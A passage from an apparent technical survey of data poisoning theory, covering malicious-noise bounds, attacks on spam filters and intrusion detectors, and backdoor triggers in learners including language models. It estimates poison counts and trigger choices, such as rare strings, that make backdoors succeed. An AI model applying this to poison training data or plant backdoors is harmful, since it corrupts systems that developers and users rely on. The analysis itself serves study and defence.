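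Shen then removed the dependence on α altogether, so that the same noise rate is tolerable however small an error the learner is asked for. This requires two assumptions. The clean inputs must come from a mixture of at most 64 log-concave clusters, and they must all keep a certain distance, the margin, from the boundary between the two labels. The algorithm has two steps:

1. Give each example a weight between 0 and 1 such that the weighted variance is not too large in any direction. This limits the pull of far-out poisoned points, much as the filter for estimating a mean does.
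2. Find the halfspace with the smallest weighted hinge loss, a penalty that is zero for examples well on the correct side and grows steadily with distance on the wrong side.

This is consistent with the limit of α/(1+α), because Kearns and Li's proof requires an input that is the only place where the two rules disagree. Under Shen's assumptions, nearly every clean example has many clean neighbours at a similar distance from the boundary. A halfspace that gets one of them wrong also does badly on its neighbours, so the poison has to outweigh the whole neighbourhood, which is a fixed share of the data.

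The constant noise rate in Shen's theorem, however, can be at most 2⁻³², or one example in 4.3 billion. At that rate, a dataset with as many examples as the Olmo 3 training mix has documents would contain less than one poisoned example. Zeng and Shen (2025), in *Attribute-Efficient PAC Learning of Sparse Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate*, allow one in 268 million for halfspaces in which only a few features matter, with a sample size that depends mainly on the number of relevant features. Neither paper tries hard to optimise its constant, and Zeng and Shen mention that theirs could rise to about 0.2% divided by the square of the number of clusters. But Shen writes that the approach can't get close to 50%.

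Li (2026), in *Sum-of-Squares Degree Barriers for the Reweighted-Hinge Method in Robust Halfspace Learning*, traces part of the problem to the use of variance in the first step. Suppose that 1% of the examples are poisoned and lie 10 standard deviations out, where some clean examples also lie. The poisoned examples add 1% × 10² = 1 to a variance that is normally about 1, which isn't enough to detect them, and they exert a pull of 1% × 10 = 0.1. The surviving pull is of order √η, much more than η. A check on fourth powers would detect them, because they add 1% × 10⁴ = 100. Li gives algorithms that check higher powers and tolerate more noise, but they take much more computing time. The barriers Li proves apply to this family of methods, not to every efficient algorithm.

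Li also proves that, even for log-concave mixtures with a margin, no learner can guarantee an error below η/(2(1 − η)). This is consistent with Shen's theorem because Li's construction uses at least (1 − η)/η clusters, far more than 64 when η is small. The adversary needs a cluster about as rare as the poison, with no nearby data from which to infer the right label. The web has an enormous number of small, unusual clusters of text, so the original limit is probably a better guide to it than theorems that assume a few large clusters.

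The latest advance on nasty noise is *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, by Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026). Blanc had shown that an error of η + β is possible when the distribution is known, but not how to achieve it efficiently. Klivans and colleagues found an algorithm that does so, given a procedure for finding the rule with the fewest disagreements. For halfspaces on normally distributed inputs, they don't need that procedure. *The Power of Iterative Filtering for Supervised Learning with (Heavy) Contamination* (2025) had reached an error of 2η + β in that setting. The new algorithm's running time is about d^(1/β²), ignoring constants and logarithms. That is polynomial in d for any fixed β, but the exponent is around 100 for an excess error of 10%, so the result is only of theoretical interest.

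### A fixed number of poisoned examples

Each of these positive results shows that there is a learner whose hypothesis, with high probability, has a small average error on inputs from the clean distribution. The results don't cover other algorithms a developer might use. They also don't rule out a backdoor, because a hypothesis with a small average error can still be wrong on every input that contains a rare trigger.

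If the adversary has a fixed number m of poisoned examples, the noise rate is η = m/n, and Kearns and Li's lower limit on the error becomes

$$\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}=\frac{m}{n-m},$$

which goes to zero as n grows. When m is small compared with n, this is practically m/n, so more clean data dilutes a fixed number of poisoned examples here just as it does for the median. In terms of the proof, 250 poisoned copies of u can produce a tie only if there are about 250 clean copies, and in a larger sample only a rarer input has so few.

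The learner could avoid the poison by using less data. Blanc and colleagues note that if η is far below 1/s, a random sample of s examples is probably clean. If 250 of a billion examples are poisoned, a random sample of a million has a 78% chance of containing none of them. A learner with no defences would then work, provided that a thousandth of the data is enough for the task.

More clean data also reduces the error that the learner would make without any poison, and this changes the comparison. In a variant of Blanc's theorem, the sample size grows only as d/β, leaving out logarithms, if the learner accepts an error slightly above the optimum. With n examples, β is then about d/n, and the total error is roughly

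$$\frac{m/2+d}{n}.$$

A thousand times more clean data cuts both the harm from a fixed number of poisoned examples and the learner's ordinary error by a factor of about a thousand. Whatever the sample size, 250 poisoned examples hardly matter if the class has a VC dimension of a million, but they may account for most of the remaining error if the class is very simple.

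## Poisoning bounds in computer security research, 2004 to 2012

The learners in these theorems train once, on a single sample. Many spam filters and intrusion detectors of the 2000s kept learning from incoming data, some of which came from attackers. Security researchers wanted to know how much hostile data such a system could tolerate. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) surveys the early work, including Wagner's 2004 observation that a few false readings can corrupt the averages computed in sensor networks.

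### What carried over from theory

In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (2006), Barreno, Nelson and colleagues cited Kearns and Li's limit on the poisoned fraction as the earliest theoretical work they knew of on learning against an adversary. In 2010, Barreno and colleagues called the limit useful but added that not all learning systems fit the PAC model. They recommended comparing algorithms by their breakdown point, a measure from robust statistics, before choosing one. They also wrote that anyone analysing an attack should consider what fraction of the training data the attacker controls.

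Barreno and colleagues were less satisfied with the assumption that training and test data come from the same distribution. In Kearns and Li's model, the trained hypothesis is tested on ordinary inputs, but a spammer also chooses which messages to send once the filter is running. If the filter is wrong about 1% of possible messages, a spammer who finds that 1% can send only those messages. Barreno and colleagues therefore describe a game in which the attacker picks one procedure for producing training data and another for producing the inputs that determine the defender's losses.

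The malicious noise model makes the attacker too strong in one respect, because it lets them choose labels. A spammer often can't do this, since somebody else labels the training mail. In their experiments, Barreno and colleagues assume that every attack message enters the training set labelled as spam. Their attacker can write anything in the body of a message but has little control over the headers.

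They also discuss a defence that does not assume a limit on the fraction of poisoned data. The defender runs several classifiers, called experts, and gives more weight to those with a better record. In some versions, the combined classifier does almost as well as the best expert in the long run, even if the attacker chooses every example. This guarantee is useful only if at least one expert is good.

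### Moving a spherical detector

The first bound concerns a simple intrusion detector. It represents each piece of network traffic as a point, draws a sphere of fixed radius around the mean of its training data, and raises an alarm for anything outside. From time to time it retrains on new traffic, but only on points it has classified as normal. The attacker wants to move the sphere to cover a particular intrusion that lies outside it.

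The best place for each attack point is on the edge of the sphere, in the direction of the intrusion. Any further out and the detector would reject it. Let D be the distance the centre has moved towards the target, measured in radii, and m the number of attack points. Barreno and colleagues first suppose that there is no clean data at all and that the detector retrains T times. They show that

$$D \le T-(T-1)\,m^{-1/(T-1)}.$$

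Patience pays here. With 100 points, an attacker who uses them all in one round moves the centre by one radius. Two rounds give 1.99 radii, three give 2.8, and adding one point per round gives about 5.2. With unlimited rounds, the attacker needs at least

$$m \ge e^{D-1}$$

points, or 55 for a distance of five radii. This is a pure count, but only because there is no clean data for the attacker to outweigh.

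If the detector starts with n clean points, the calculation changes:

1. Suppose it has already accepted k − 1 attack points. The attacker places the next one a full radius from the current centre.
2. The new mean is an average over n + k points, so it moves by 1/(n + k) of a radius.
3. After m attack points, the centre has moved by

$$D=\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{1}{n+k}\;\le\;\ln\!\left(1+\frac{m}{n}\right).$$

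4. Solving for m gives the attacker's minimum effort:

$$m \ge n\,(e^{D}-1).$$

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, credit this result to a 2006 paper by Nelson and Joseph and give the proof above. They call the effort exponential because each further radius multiplies the total data by at least e, or about 2.7.

The bound is a number of points, but for a given distance that number is proportional to the amount of clean data already seen. Moving the sphere by one radius takes at least 1,718 attack points against 1,000 clean ones, and 1.7 million against a million. In both cases, the attacker must supply at least 63% of the data. To move the sphere D radii, the poisoned share has to reach 1 − e^(−D), which agrees with the fixed-fraction hypothesis even though nobody assumed a fraction to derive it.

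As with the clipped mean, each point has limited influence, here because the detector does not learn from points outside the sphere. But the sphere moves with its centre, so an attacker who keeps adding points can eventually move it any distance.

### Detectors that forget

A detector that keeps everything has trouble adjusting when normal traffic changes, for instance between day and night. Kloft and Laskov therefore study one that works from a window of n points and makes room for each new point by discarding an old one. In the version that is easiest to analyse, it takes out one point's worth of the current mean instead of a real data point. Each attack point then moves the centre by 1/n of a radius, however many came before, so

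$$D=\frac{m}{n}.$$

The number of attack points needed is now proportional to the window size, because clean data that has left the window no longer protects the detector. With a window of 1,000, a thousand consecutive attack points move the sphere by one radius, whether the detector has processed ten thousand requests or ten billion. The required poison count therefore stays constant as the total amount of data grows.

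Forgetting also helps the detector recover. If the attack stops and the detector accepts all the clean traffic that follows, about 37% of the displacement remains after 1,000 clean points, and practically none after 10,000. A detector that keeps every point is harder to displace but recovers more slowly. If it had 1,200 points when the attack stopped, about 11% of its displacement would remain after 10,000 clean points.

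Other ways of choosing the point to discard don't help much. Removing a random point gives the same result on average, and removing the oldest is about as weak. Kloft and Laskov hoped that removing the new point's nearest neighbour would work better, because this keeps the window varied. But when they simulated 500 attack points against a window of 100 in spaces of 2 to 100 dimensions, the displacement still grew in proportion to the number of attack points, and it grew faster in higher dimensions. In two dimensions, a typical point has a neighbour close by, so replacing that neighbour with the new point barely moves the mean, but in a hundred dimensions even the nearest neighbour is far away, so replacing it moves the mean further.

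They then attacked this version with real web traffic. The window held 250 requests, and the targets were 20 known exploits. To make the detector accept a target exploit, the attacker had to overwrite 2% to 35% of the window, or roughly 5 to 88 requests.

### An attacker with a share of the traffic

An attacker who supplies every new point is an extreme case, because a working system also receives ordinary traffic. Kloft and Laskov next suppose that each new point comes from the attacker with probability ν, which corresponds to ε in Huber's mixture. They also assume that clean points are centred on the sphere's original position and, for now, that the detector accepts all of them.

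An attack point pushes the centre forward by 1/n of a radius, while a clean point pulls it back by D/n on average. The further the sphere has moved, the stronger the pull. After i new points, clean and poisoned together, the expected displacement is

$$E(D_i)=\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1-\nu}{n}\right)^{i}\right]\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}\;\le\;\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

The limit, where push and pull balance, is the ratio of bad data to good, as in Kearns and Li's bound. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the sphere by about 0.053 radii on average, no matter how long the attack lasts. To move it D radii, the attacker needs at least D/(1 + D) of the traffic. The window size n affects how long the attack takes but not the share of traffic it requires.

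The table compares the attacker's minimum effort in the three settings.

| Distance D, in radii | All data kept: attack points against 1,000 clean ones | Window of 1,000, attacker sends everything: attack points | Window of any size, mixed traffic: attacker's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 62 | 60 | 5.7% |
| 0.18 | 197 | 180 | 15.3% |
| 1 | 1,718 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 3 | 19,086 | 3,000 | 75% |

Kloft and Laskov conclude that an attacker with too small a share fails even with infinite effort. (Their sentence saying so has the inequality reversed.) The conclusion holds only for the centre's average displacement, because the centre fluctuates. For a window of 1,000 and a share of 5%, their variance bound allows a standard deviation of up to 0.024, nearly half the limit on the average. The fluctuations shrink as the window grows. In a simulation with a window of 100,000, the displacement followed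 the formula closely over 500,000 steps.

The assumption that the detector accepts all clean points is also too generous. As the sphere moves, some clean points end up outside, the detector rejects them, and they stop pulling it back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to monitor the rate of false alarms on clean traffic and to restore a safe state if it exceeds some value φ. The limit on the expected displacement then becomes

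$$\frac{\nu+\varphi(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\varphi)}.$$

With ν = 5% and φ = 0.5%, this is 0.058 instead of 0.053.

They tested the predictions on web requests recorded over ten days at a Fraunhofer institute in Germany. For the 20 exploits, the sphere had to move by between 0.058 and 0.179 radii, which was predicted to require 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic. In simulated attacks, the most distant exploit failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%, while the nearest failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%. The first two rows of the table show that the effort grows exponentially with distance when the detector keeps all its data and linearly when it doesn't, but this difference hardly matters at such short distances.

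The attacker needs both a large enough share of the traffic and enough attack points, and the number of points needed rises as the share falls. For the most distant exploit and a window of 1,000 points, the formula for the expected displacement gives 179 attack points if the attacker sends all the traffic. With half the traffic, the attacker needs about 197 attack points among 390 new points. This rises to 315 among 1,570 at 20%, and 535 among 3,340 at 16%. At 15%, the average displacement never gets far enough. A detector that started with 1,000 clean points and kept all its data would have the same minimum share, but an attacker with 16% of the traffic would need some 4,400 attack points among 27,000 new ones.

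An earlier version of the paper, Kloft and Laskov (2010), calls it natural in security applications to assume that the attacker is limited to a share of the data, because it may be difficult to send more than a certain amount compared with the innocent traffic. The 2012 version drops this remark and says that realistic values of ν depend on the application. Both versions argue that 5% or more of the traffic to a very popular site would be extremely expensive to produce. This is plausible because clean traffic keeps arriving, so the attacker has to keep sending traffic to maintain that share. The argument would not apply to an attacker who can plant data once and have the learner keep it.

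### One per cent of a spam filter's training mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues reported in 2008 that they could make the spam filter SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages. SpamBayes learns a score for each word, which approximates the probability that a message containing the word is spam. It combines the scores of the words in a message to label it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

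In their untargeted "dictionary attack", the attacker sends messages containing as many different words as possible. The user marks them as spam, and the filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam. Legitimate mail then goes to the spam folder until the user gives up and turns the filter off. The experiments, which Barreno and colleagues also describe, used a public collection of 92,189 emails. The filter trained on 10,000 of them, half spam, so 1% is about 100 attack messages. A list of 90,000 words common in Usenet discussion groups did more harm than an English dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings.

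A simplified calculation shows how so few messages can matter. Suppose a word occurs in 50 of the 5,000 legitimate messages and 10 of the 5,000 spam messages, so 17% of the messages containing it are spam. Adding 100 attack messages that contain the word raises this to 69%. If the inbox were ten times as large, with the word just as common, the same 100 messages would raise it only to 29%. The dilution depends on how many of the original messages contain the word, so a rare word that occurs in only five legitimate messages and one spam message would go from 17% to 95% even in the larger inbox.

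The "focused attack" tries to block one legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker guesses some of the words the message will contain and puts them in the attack messages. Barreno and colleagues tried this on 200 target messages with an inbox of 5,000, giving the attacker a 50% chance of guessing each word. The attack affected the target about as much as the Usenet dictionary attack did. The scores of the guessed words rose a lot, while those of the other words fell only slightly.

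These results are reported as percentages, but the published curves show only one inbox size for each attack, so it is unclear whether an attack on an inbox of 100,000 messages would need 1,000 attack messages or 100. The percentage also depends on whether it measures messages or words. If an ordinary email has 300 words, then 10,000 of them contain 3 million words, while 100 attack messages with 90,000 words each contain 9 million. The attacker would control 1% of the messages and about three quarters of the text.

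Reject On Negative Impact, one of the defences that Barreno and colleagues propose, doesn't require an estimate of the fraction of poisoned data. The defender trains one filter with a suspect message and one without, then compares them on messages with known labels. If the suspect message causes substantially more errors, the defender leaves it out. The defence tests messages one at a time, so it suits attacks in which a single message does visible harm.

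Rubinstein, Nelson and Huang studied poisoning in network monitoring, using detectors that learn a model of normal traffic and flag deviations from it. An attacker who can manipulate the training traffic may cause the detector to miss a later attack. As with the sphere, the aim is to make something abnormal look normal, whereas the dictionary attack does the reverse.

### When the attacker writes all the relevant examples

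An attacker's share of all traffic can be misleading if the learner draws its conclusions from a small part of that traffic. For example, programs that generate signatures for computer worms collect samples of a worm, look for strings of bytes that the samples have in common, and block traffic that contains those strings. The worm's author wrote every sample, so the attacker controls 100% of the examples that define the worm, even if the worm is a tiny part of the network's traffic.

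Barreno and colleagues describe an attack of this kind on Polygraph, a detector for worms that change their appearance. The worm's author adds unnecessary features to all the early samples, then leaves them out once Polygraph treats them as essential to the worm. All the samples are correctly labeled. If the worm's author starts with ten such features and drops one in each new wave, a learner that requires every feature common to its samples will miss ten waves before it finds the right signature.

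In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) proved that, under common assumptions, there are lower bounds on the number of mistakes any algorithm for extracting patterns in this way must make. These bounds count the learner's mistakes rather than the attacker's examples, so they can't be converted into ε or m. In the example with ten features, more harmless traffic wouldn't show which of the shared features the worm needs.

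Autograph, another signature generator, has a similar weakness. It identifies infected machines by their behaviour, then learns blocking rules from the traffic they send. In an attack by Chung and Mok, which Barreno and colleagues also describe, a machine scans the network so that Autograph classifies it as infected. The machine then sends packets that resemble legitimate requests to some service, and Autograph learns to block those requests. Clean traffic from other machines does little to dilute this attack, because Autograph learns its rules only from machines it classifies as infected.

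### Did the 2000s assume a fixed fraction?

Souly and colleagues were writing about the pretraining of language models when they remarked that earlier research assumed a fixed percentage. The remark would be only partly true of security research in the 2000s. Kloft and Laskov assumed a fixed share in one of their theorems, and Nelson and colleagues reported their attack as a percentage. But the earliest displacement bounds are stated as numbers of attack points, as is the result for a detector with a fixed window. The signature research fits neither the percentage nor the count description.

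The attackers in this literature mostly add data. The usual reason, given in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012), is that an attacker can rarely get into an existing training database but can often supply new examples, for instance to the decoy machines that collect malware. A count of added examples is the natural measure of such an attacker's budget. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, by Huang, Joseph and colleagues, treats the limits on an adversary as varying with the application.

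How the required amount of poisoned data grows with the clean data matters more than whether it is expressed as a count or a fraction. When the spherical detector keeps all its data, the bound is a count that grows in proportion to n, as the fixed-fraction hypothesis predicts. The exceptions are systems in which most of the clean data doesn't affect the attacker's target, because the detector no longer uses it or never used it for the relevant rule. The experiments on SpamBayes and web traffic didn't test for such an exception by holding the number of attack examples fixed while the clean data grew.

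## Average error and error on triggered inputs

An attacker who plants a backdoor with a rare trigger writes most or all of the training examples that contain it, just as the worm's author writes every sample a signature generator learns from. Theorems about learning from noisy data give little assurance here because they concern average error. With 250 poisoned examples in a billion, Kearns and Li's limit on the error is one in four million, but a model can stay within that limit and still do what the attacker wants every time the trigger appears.

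### Why a low average error permits a backdoor

Suppose that clean inputs come from a distribution D, as in PAC learning, and that a share p of them contain the trigger. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A learning guarantee limits the average error α on fresh inputs from D.
2. Errors on triggered inputs add at most p to this average, because only a share p of clean inputs contain the trigger.
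3. If p is no larger than α, a hypothesis can be wrong on every triggered input, right on all others, and still satisfy the guarantee.
4. The attacker decides when to use the trigger, so its rarity in clean data doesn't limit how often the model meets it after release.
5. The poisoned examples favour such a hypothesis. It fits them as well as the clean data, while an honest hypothesis fits only the clean data.

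The first four steps show only that the guarantee doesn't rule out a backdoor. The fifth gives a reason to expect one, but only if the model is flexible enough to treat triggered inputs differently from all others and the training procedure puts some weight on fitting a few hundred unusual examples.

The guarantee offers some protection if p is larger than α, because the model is then wrong on at most a fraction α/p of triggered inputs. For example, if a learner reaches Kearns and Li's limit with 250 poisoned examples in a billion, and one clean input in a million contains the trigger, the learner is wrong on at most 25% of triggered inputs. If only one in ten million contains it, α/p is 250% and the guarantee is useless. Ten times as much clean data would lower the two values of α/p to 2.5% and 25%. More clean data doesn't help if the trigger never occurs in it.

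### Conditional contamination

The ordinary contamination fraction compares the poison with the whole corpus. For a backdoor, it seems more sensible to compare it with the clean documents that contain the trigger. There are about np of these, so the poisoned share among all documents with the trigger is

$$c=\frac{m}{m+np}.$$

Conditional contamination is the fraction of documents containing the trigger that are poisoned. It is almost equal to ε if every clean document contains the trigger, and 100% if none does, regardless of the size of the corpus. The table gives its value for 250 poisoned documents.

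| Clean documents with the trigger | Corpus of 1 million | Corpus of 100 million | Corpus of 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One in a million | 99.6% | 71% | 20% |
| One in a thousand | 20% | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| All | 0.025% | 0.00025% | 0.000025% |

The 20% figure corresponds to 250 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones, the same one-to-four ratio that gave the 25% limit above.

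This suggests a prediction about how much poison an attacker needs. Suppose that a backdoor takes some minimum number m₀ of poisoned documents, and also a conditional contamination of at least c₀. Then

$$m^*=\max\left(m_0,\ \frac{c_0}{1-c_0}\,np\right).$$

Suppose m₀ is 250 and c₀ is 50%, so the second term is np. If the trigger appears in one clean document per million, the attacker needs 250 poisoned documents in any corpus of up to 250 million. Above that size, the number grows in proportion to the corpus, reaching 1,000 at one billion documents and 10,000 at ten billion. If the trigger appeared in one clean document per thousand, the attacker would need a million poisoned documents in a corpus of one billion. With a made-up string as the trigger, the attacker would need 250 at any corpus size.

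Dilution should therefore matter for triggers that are common in clean text but not for those that are absent from it. This conclusion is derived and has not yet been tested, and the 50% threshold is arbitrary. A direct test would hold m and n fixed and vary only the number of clean documents that contain the trigger.

The share c can't determine the outcome alone, so the prediction also needs a minimum count of poisoned documents. For a string that clean text never contains, c is 100% even with a single poisoned document, yet Souly and colleagues saw no successful backdoor with 100. The formula also counts clean documents that contain the trigger but may be irrelevant to the planted behaviour. For instance, a file path in an error log doesn't show which command an assistant should run when it sees that path. Such documents should count for less in np, but it's unclear how much less.

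A more serious omission is what the model infers from similar inputs without the trigger. A language model has trained on many documents in which a stray string doesn't affect the surrounding text, and it may generalize this to a string it has never seen. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in a much simpler setting. A learner sees tosses of d coins, each with its own bias, and must predict a toss of one of them. An attacker who can alter a share ε of all tosses can spend the whole budget on that coin, and so control a share of about εd of its tosses. This is conditional contamination with p = 1/d. But the learner might still work out the coin's bias from the others if the biases follow a pattern. Chornomaz and colleagues rule this out by having the adversary draw each bias independently at random. Strings in natural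 language are not independent in this way, so c probably overstates the attacker's influence.

### Triggers that are a matter of degree

A string is either in a document or not, but a trigger in an image may be a faint pattern that clean images contain to some extent by chance. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, model this kind of trigger as a fixed shift s, which the attacker adds to a share ε of the inputs before relabelling them. If ν is the density of clean inputs, the poisoned share of the data at a point x is

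$$c(x)=\frac{\varepsilon\,\nu(x-s)}{(1-\varepsilon)\,\nu(x)+\varepsilon\,\nu(x-s)}.$$

The clean density ν(x) plays the role that p played for strings. If clean inputs follow a normal distribution in the direction of the shift, the attacker must move an average input √(2 ln((1 − ε)/ε)) standard deviations to reach a point where poisoned and clean data are equally common. This distance is 3.7 standard deviations at ε = 0.1% and 5.5 at 250 in a billion. Because the tail of a normal distribution falls so quickly, the attacker can make up for having 4,000 times less poison with a trigger about one and a half times as large.

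Wang and colleagues conclude that a backdoor's success depends on the share of training data that is poisoned, the trigger and the distribution of clean data. For a given size of trigger, the most effective trigger shifts inputs in the direction in which the density of clean data falls most. If clean data don't vary at all in some direction, an arbitrarily small shift in that direction is enough for the backdoor to succeed.

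### When a model has room for a backdoor

The fifth step of the argument assumed that some hypothesis fits both the clean data and the poison. Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, worked out when this is true. Their attacker takes m random inputs with one label and applies a "patch", a change such as a small mark that doesn't alter the true label. The attacker then gives these inputs the opposite label and adds them to the clean data. The learner chooses a rule from its class that makes no mistakes on the combined data. The attack succeeds if the chosen rule gives the attacker's label to nearly all patched inputs, however many clean examples there are.

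Whether this is possible depends on what Manoj and Blum call memorization capacity. It is the largest number k for which there are k separate sets of inputs such that, for every way of assigning one label to each set, the class contains a rule that gives those labels and still agrees with the true rule on clean data with probability 1. The capacity measures how much else a rule can fit without losing accuracy on clean data, and it lies between zero and the VC dimension.

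A spam filter that adds up word scores has a large memorization capacity. Suppose that ordinary messages score between −10 and 10, with positive scores meaning spam, and that some nonsense word never occurs in them. The attacker supplies spam messages that contain the word and are labeled "legitimate". Giving the word a score of −20 fits all of these messages, since even the highest-scoring spam then totals −10, and it doesn't affect ordinary mail, which never contains the word. If the filter has scores for 50,000 words and clean mail uses 40,000, its memorization capacity is at least 10,000, enough to hold 10,000 separate backdoors at once. The attacker may not need to know which features are unused. Manoj and Blum proved that a random direction works as a trigger with high probability if the number of dimensions is large enough compared with the number the clean data occupy.

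At the other extreme are rules that divide space with a plane through the origin, when the clean data fill a ball around the origin. Every rule except the true one has a tilted plane, which puts a wedge of clean data on the wrong side. For evenly spread data in two dimensions, a tilt of one degree mislabels 0.56% of the clean inputs. A model can't learn a backdoor without making errors on clean data, so the capacity is zero and no patch succeeds.

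Clean data that covers the whole space is not always enough to prevent errors on triggered inputs. Suppose inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the true label changes once as the input increases. If the class allows up to five changes, a rule can give the wrong label at two isolated points and still be correct with probability 1, because a single point has probability zero. Language models are presumably closer to this flexible class than to classifiers that separate labels with a single plane.

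Manoj and Blum proved that a backdoor is possible if the attacker has a patch that takes inputs into such a set, and impossible otherwise. In the first case, it is enough for m to be of order

$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\tau},$$

where d is the VC dimension, δ is the probability that the attack fails altogether, and τ is the share of patched inputs on which the backdoor may fail. The number of clean examples doesn't enter. The learner is in effect solving two separate problems with one rule, and the poisoned examples are the training set for the second. Manoj and Blum point out that their attack needs a sufficient quantity of poison, which can be a vanishing fraction of the data. So a count was the right measure for some backdoors in theory four years before Souly and colleagues reported it in language models.

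Manoj and Blum's impossibility proof uses a strict definition of a successful attack. If patched inputs occur with probability μ in clean data, a working backdoor lowers clean accuracy by about μ. They count the attack as a failure because the learner is supposed to reach any desired accuracy given enough clean data. An attacker may accept one extra error per million clean inputs. But the poison then has to compete with about μn clean patched examples in a corpus of size n, so the number of poisoned examples required grows with the corpus.

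The formula doesn't explain the number 250 either. It gives a sufficient count, not a necessary one, and that count grows with the VC dimension, which for a neural network generally grows with the number of parameters. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the bound could run to billions of documents. The count that Souly and colleagues found also didn't rise with model size, as the bound would.

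*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) relates the number of poisoned examples needed to the trigger instead of the whole model. The trigger can be a rule, such as "any text in this style", rather than a fixed string. If the rule enters training only through the labels of examples, any procedure that plants it is also a way of learning it, so the attacker needs at least as many labelled examples as the most efficient learner would. A fixed string is among the easiest rules to learn, so it should take fewer examples to plant than most other rules. Rules that no efficient algorithm can learn can't be planted this way. In experiments on language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kaneko could plant a trigger that depended on one secret position in the input. When the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem, the backdoor worked no better than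 chance.

### Poisoning aimed at one input

Some attackers don't need a trigger because they know which input they care about. A loan applicant, for example, may want the bank's model to approve one application. In instance-targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the test input, alters up to m of the n training examples, and succeeds if the model gets that input wrong. The learner doesn't know which input the attacker has chosen. Because the input comes from the clean distribution, clean training data provide information about how to classify it, so the theoretical results differ from those for triggered inputs.

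Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, proved that any class that is learnable from clean data remains learnable if m grows more slowly than n. Their learner works by voting:

1. Split the data into about √(mn) groups of √(n/m) examples each.
2. Train a separate model on each group.
3. Label each new input by majority vote.

A billion examples divided into groups of 2,000 make 500,000 groups. If 250 of the examples are poisoned, they can affect at most 250 groups, or 0.05% of the votes, so they can change the result only when the vote is very close.

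In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) then found that the lowest achievable error is of order dε if some rule in the class is perfect on clean data, where d is again the VC dimension. This is up to d times the error that an untargeted attacker can force.

An example shows where the factor d comes from. Suppose the training set has 100 million examples and the attacker can alter 1,000 of them, so ε is 0.001%. Suppose also that 1,000 rare inputs each make up 0.001% of the data, so each occurs about 1,000 times. An attacker who doesn't know the test input can overwrite the examples of only one or two rare inputs, but one who knows it can overwrite the examples of whichever rare input will be tested. Together the rare inputs make up 1% of all test inputs, which is dε with d = 1,000.

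For a fixed number m of poisoned examples, the error is of order dm/n. With d = 1,000 and m = 250, it is about 25% when n is a million and 0.025% when n is a billion, ignoring constants. More clean data therefore dilutes a targeted attack if the target is an ordinary input, and an attacker who wants to keep the same chance of success has to poison the same fraction of the data.

The rate is worse when no rule in the class is perfect, for instance because the same input can have either label. Hanneke and colleagues proved that an attacker can then force any deterministic learner to have at least twice the error of the best rule. If the labels are nearly random, the best rule is wrong almost half the time, so the attacker can make such a learner wrong almost every time. Chornomaz and colleagues showed that randomized learners do better, with an excess error of order √(dε), and that this is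 nearly optimal.

Their argument for a single coin can be followed with ε set to 0.01%. A good learner must almost always predict tails if the coin lands heads 49% of the time, and heads if it lands heads 51% of the time. Its probability of predicting heads must therefore rise from near 0 to near 1 over a range of two percentage points in the coin's bias. The attacker can shift the apparent bias by 0.01 points either way, and the range contains 100 steps of 0.02 points. At least one step must therefore change the learner's probability by about one percentage point, which is √ε, and the attacker chooses a coin whose bias lies in that step. In the earlier example, with d = 1,000 and m = 250, the excess error at a billion examples would be around 1.6% instead of 0.025%. Predicting text is closer to this case than to the perfect one because the same words can continue in many ways. However, the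 theorem covers only yes-or-no labels.

None of these error rates covers a backdoor, because they too are averages over clean inputs.

### The best learner and ordinary training

The upper limits on the error are for learners designed to resist poison. Ordinary training may do much worse, and Gao and colleagues proved that some of this vulnerability comes from being accurate. In their example, the inputs lie on two circles, one above the other, with positive labels on the upper circle and negative labels on the lower. With a budget of 1% of the data, the attacker relabels a small arc around the target and the opposite arc on the other circle, which together contain less than 1% of the data. A tilted plane separates the relabelled data perfectly, so the data look just like a clean sample labelled by a different rule. Any learner accurate enough to learn that rule from clean data must therefore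 mislabel the target. By moving the arcs, the attacker can do this to nearly every input, one at a time.

This doesn't contradict the error of order dε, even though d is only 3 here, because Hanneke and colleagues' learner never becomes that accurate. It also takes a vote among models, but it trains each one on a block of about 1/(7ε) examples, whatever the size of the dataset. At ε = 0.1%, that is about 143 examples per model. A million examples then give about 7,000 models, of which the poison can reach at most 1,000. More data adds models without giving any of them more examples to train on, so even on clean data the guaranteed error levels off at order dε.

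Developers of language models instead train one model on all their data, because a model trained on 2,000 documents would be useless and half a million such models would hardly be better. The existence of a robust learner therefore offers them little reassurance. Gao and colleagues also attacked several standard methods, including nearest neighbours, logistic regression and convolutional networks. The more accurate methods tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they fit individual training examples more closely. Dropout and a penalty on large weights, two common ways to discourage such close fitting, didn't help.

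Manoj and Blum's attack likewise assumes a learner that accepts any rule with no training errors. A learner that also requires examples to keep a minimum distance, or margin, from the boundary between the labels can sometimes detect the poison. Suppose all clean examples keep this margin and the patch moves an input by no more than the margin. A linear rule then can't keep both the clean and the patched examples far enough from the boundary, so training produces errors that clean data wouldn't. This works only if the developer knows that the clean data has a margin and that the patch is small. It isn't obvious that a nonsense word with a score of −20 meets either condition.

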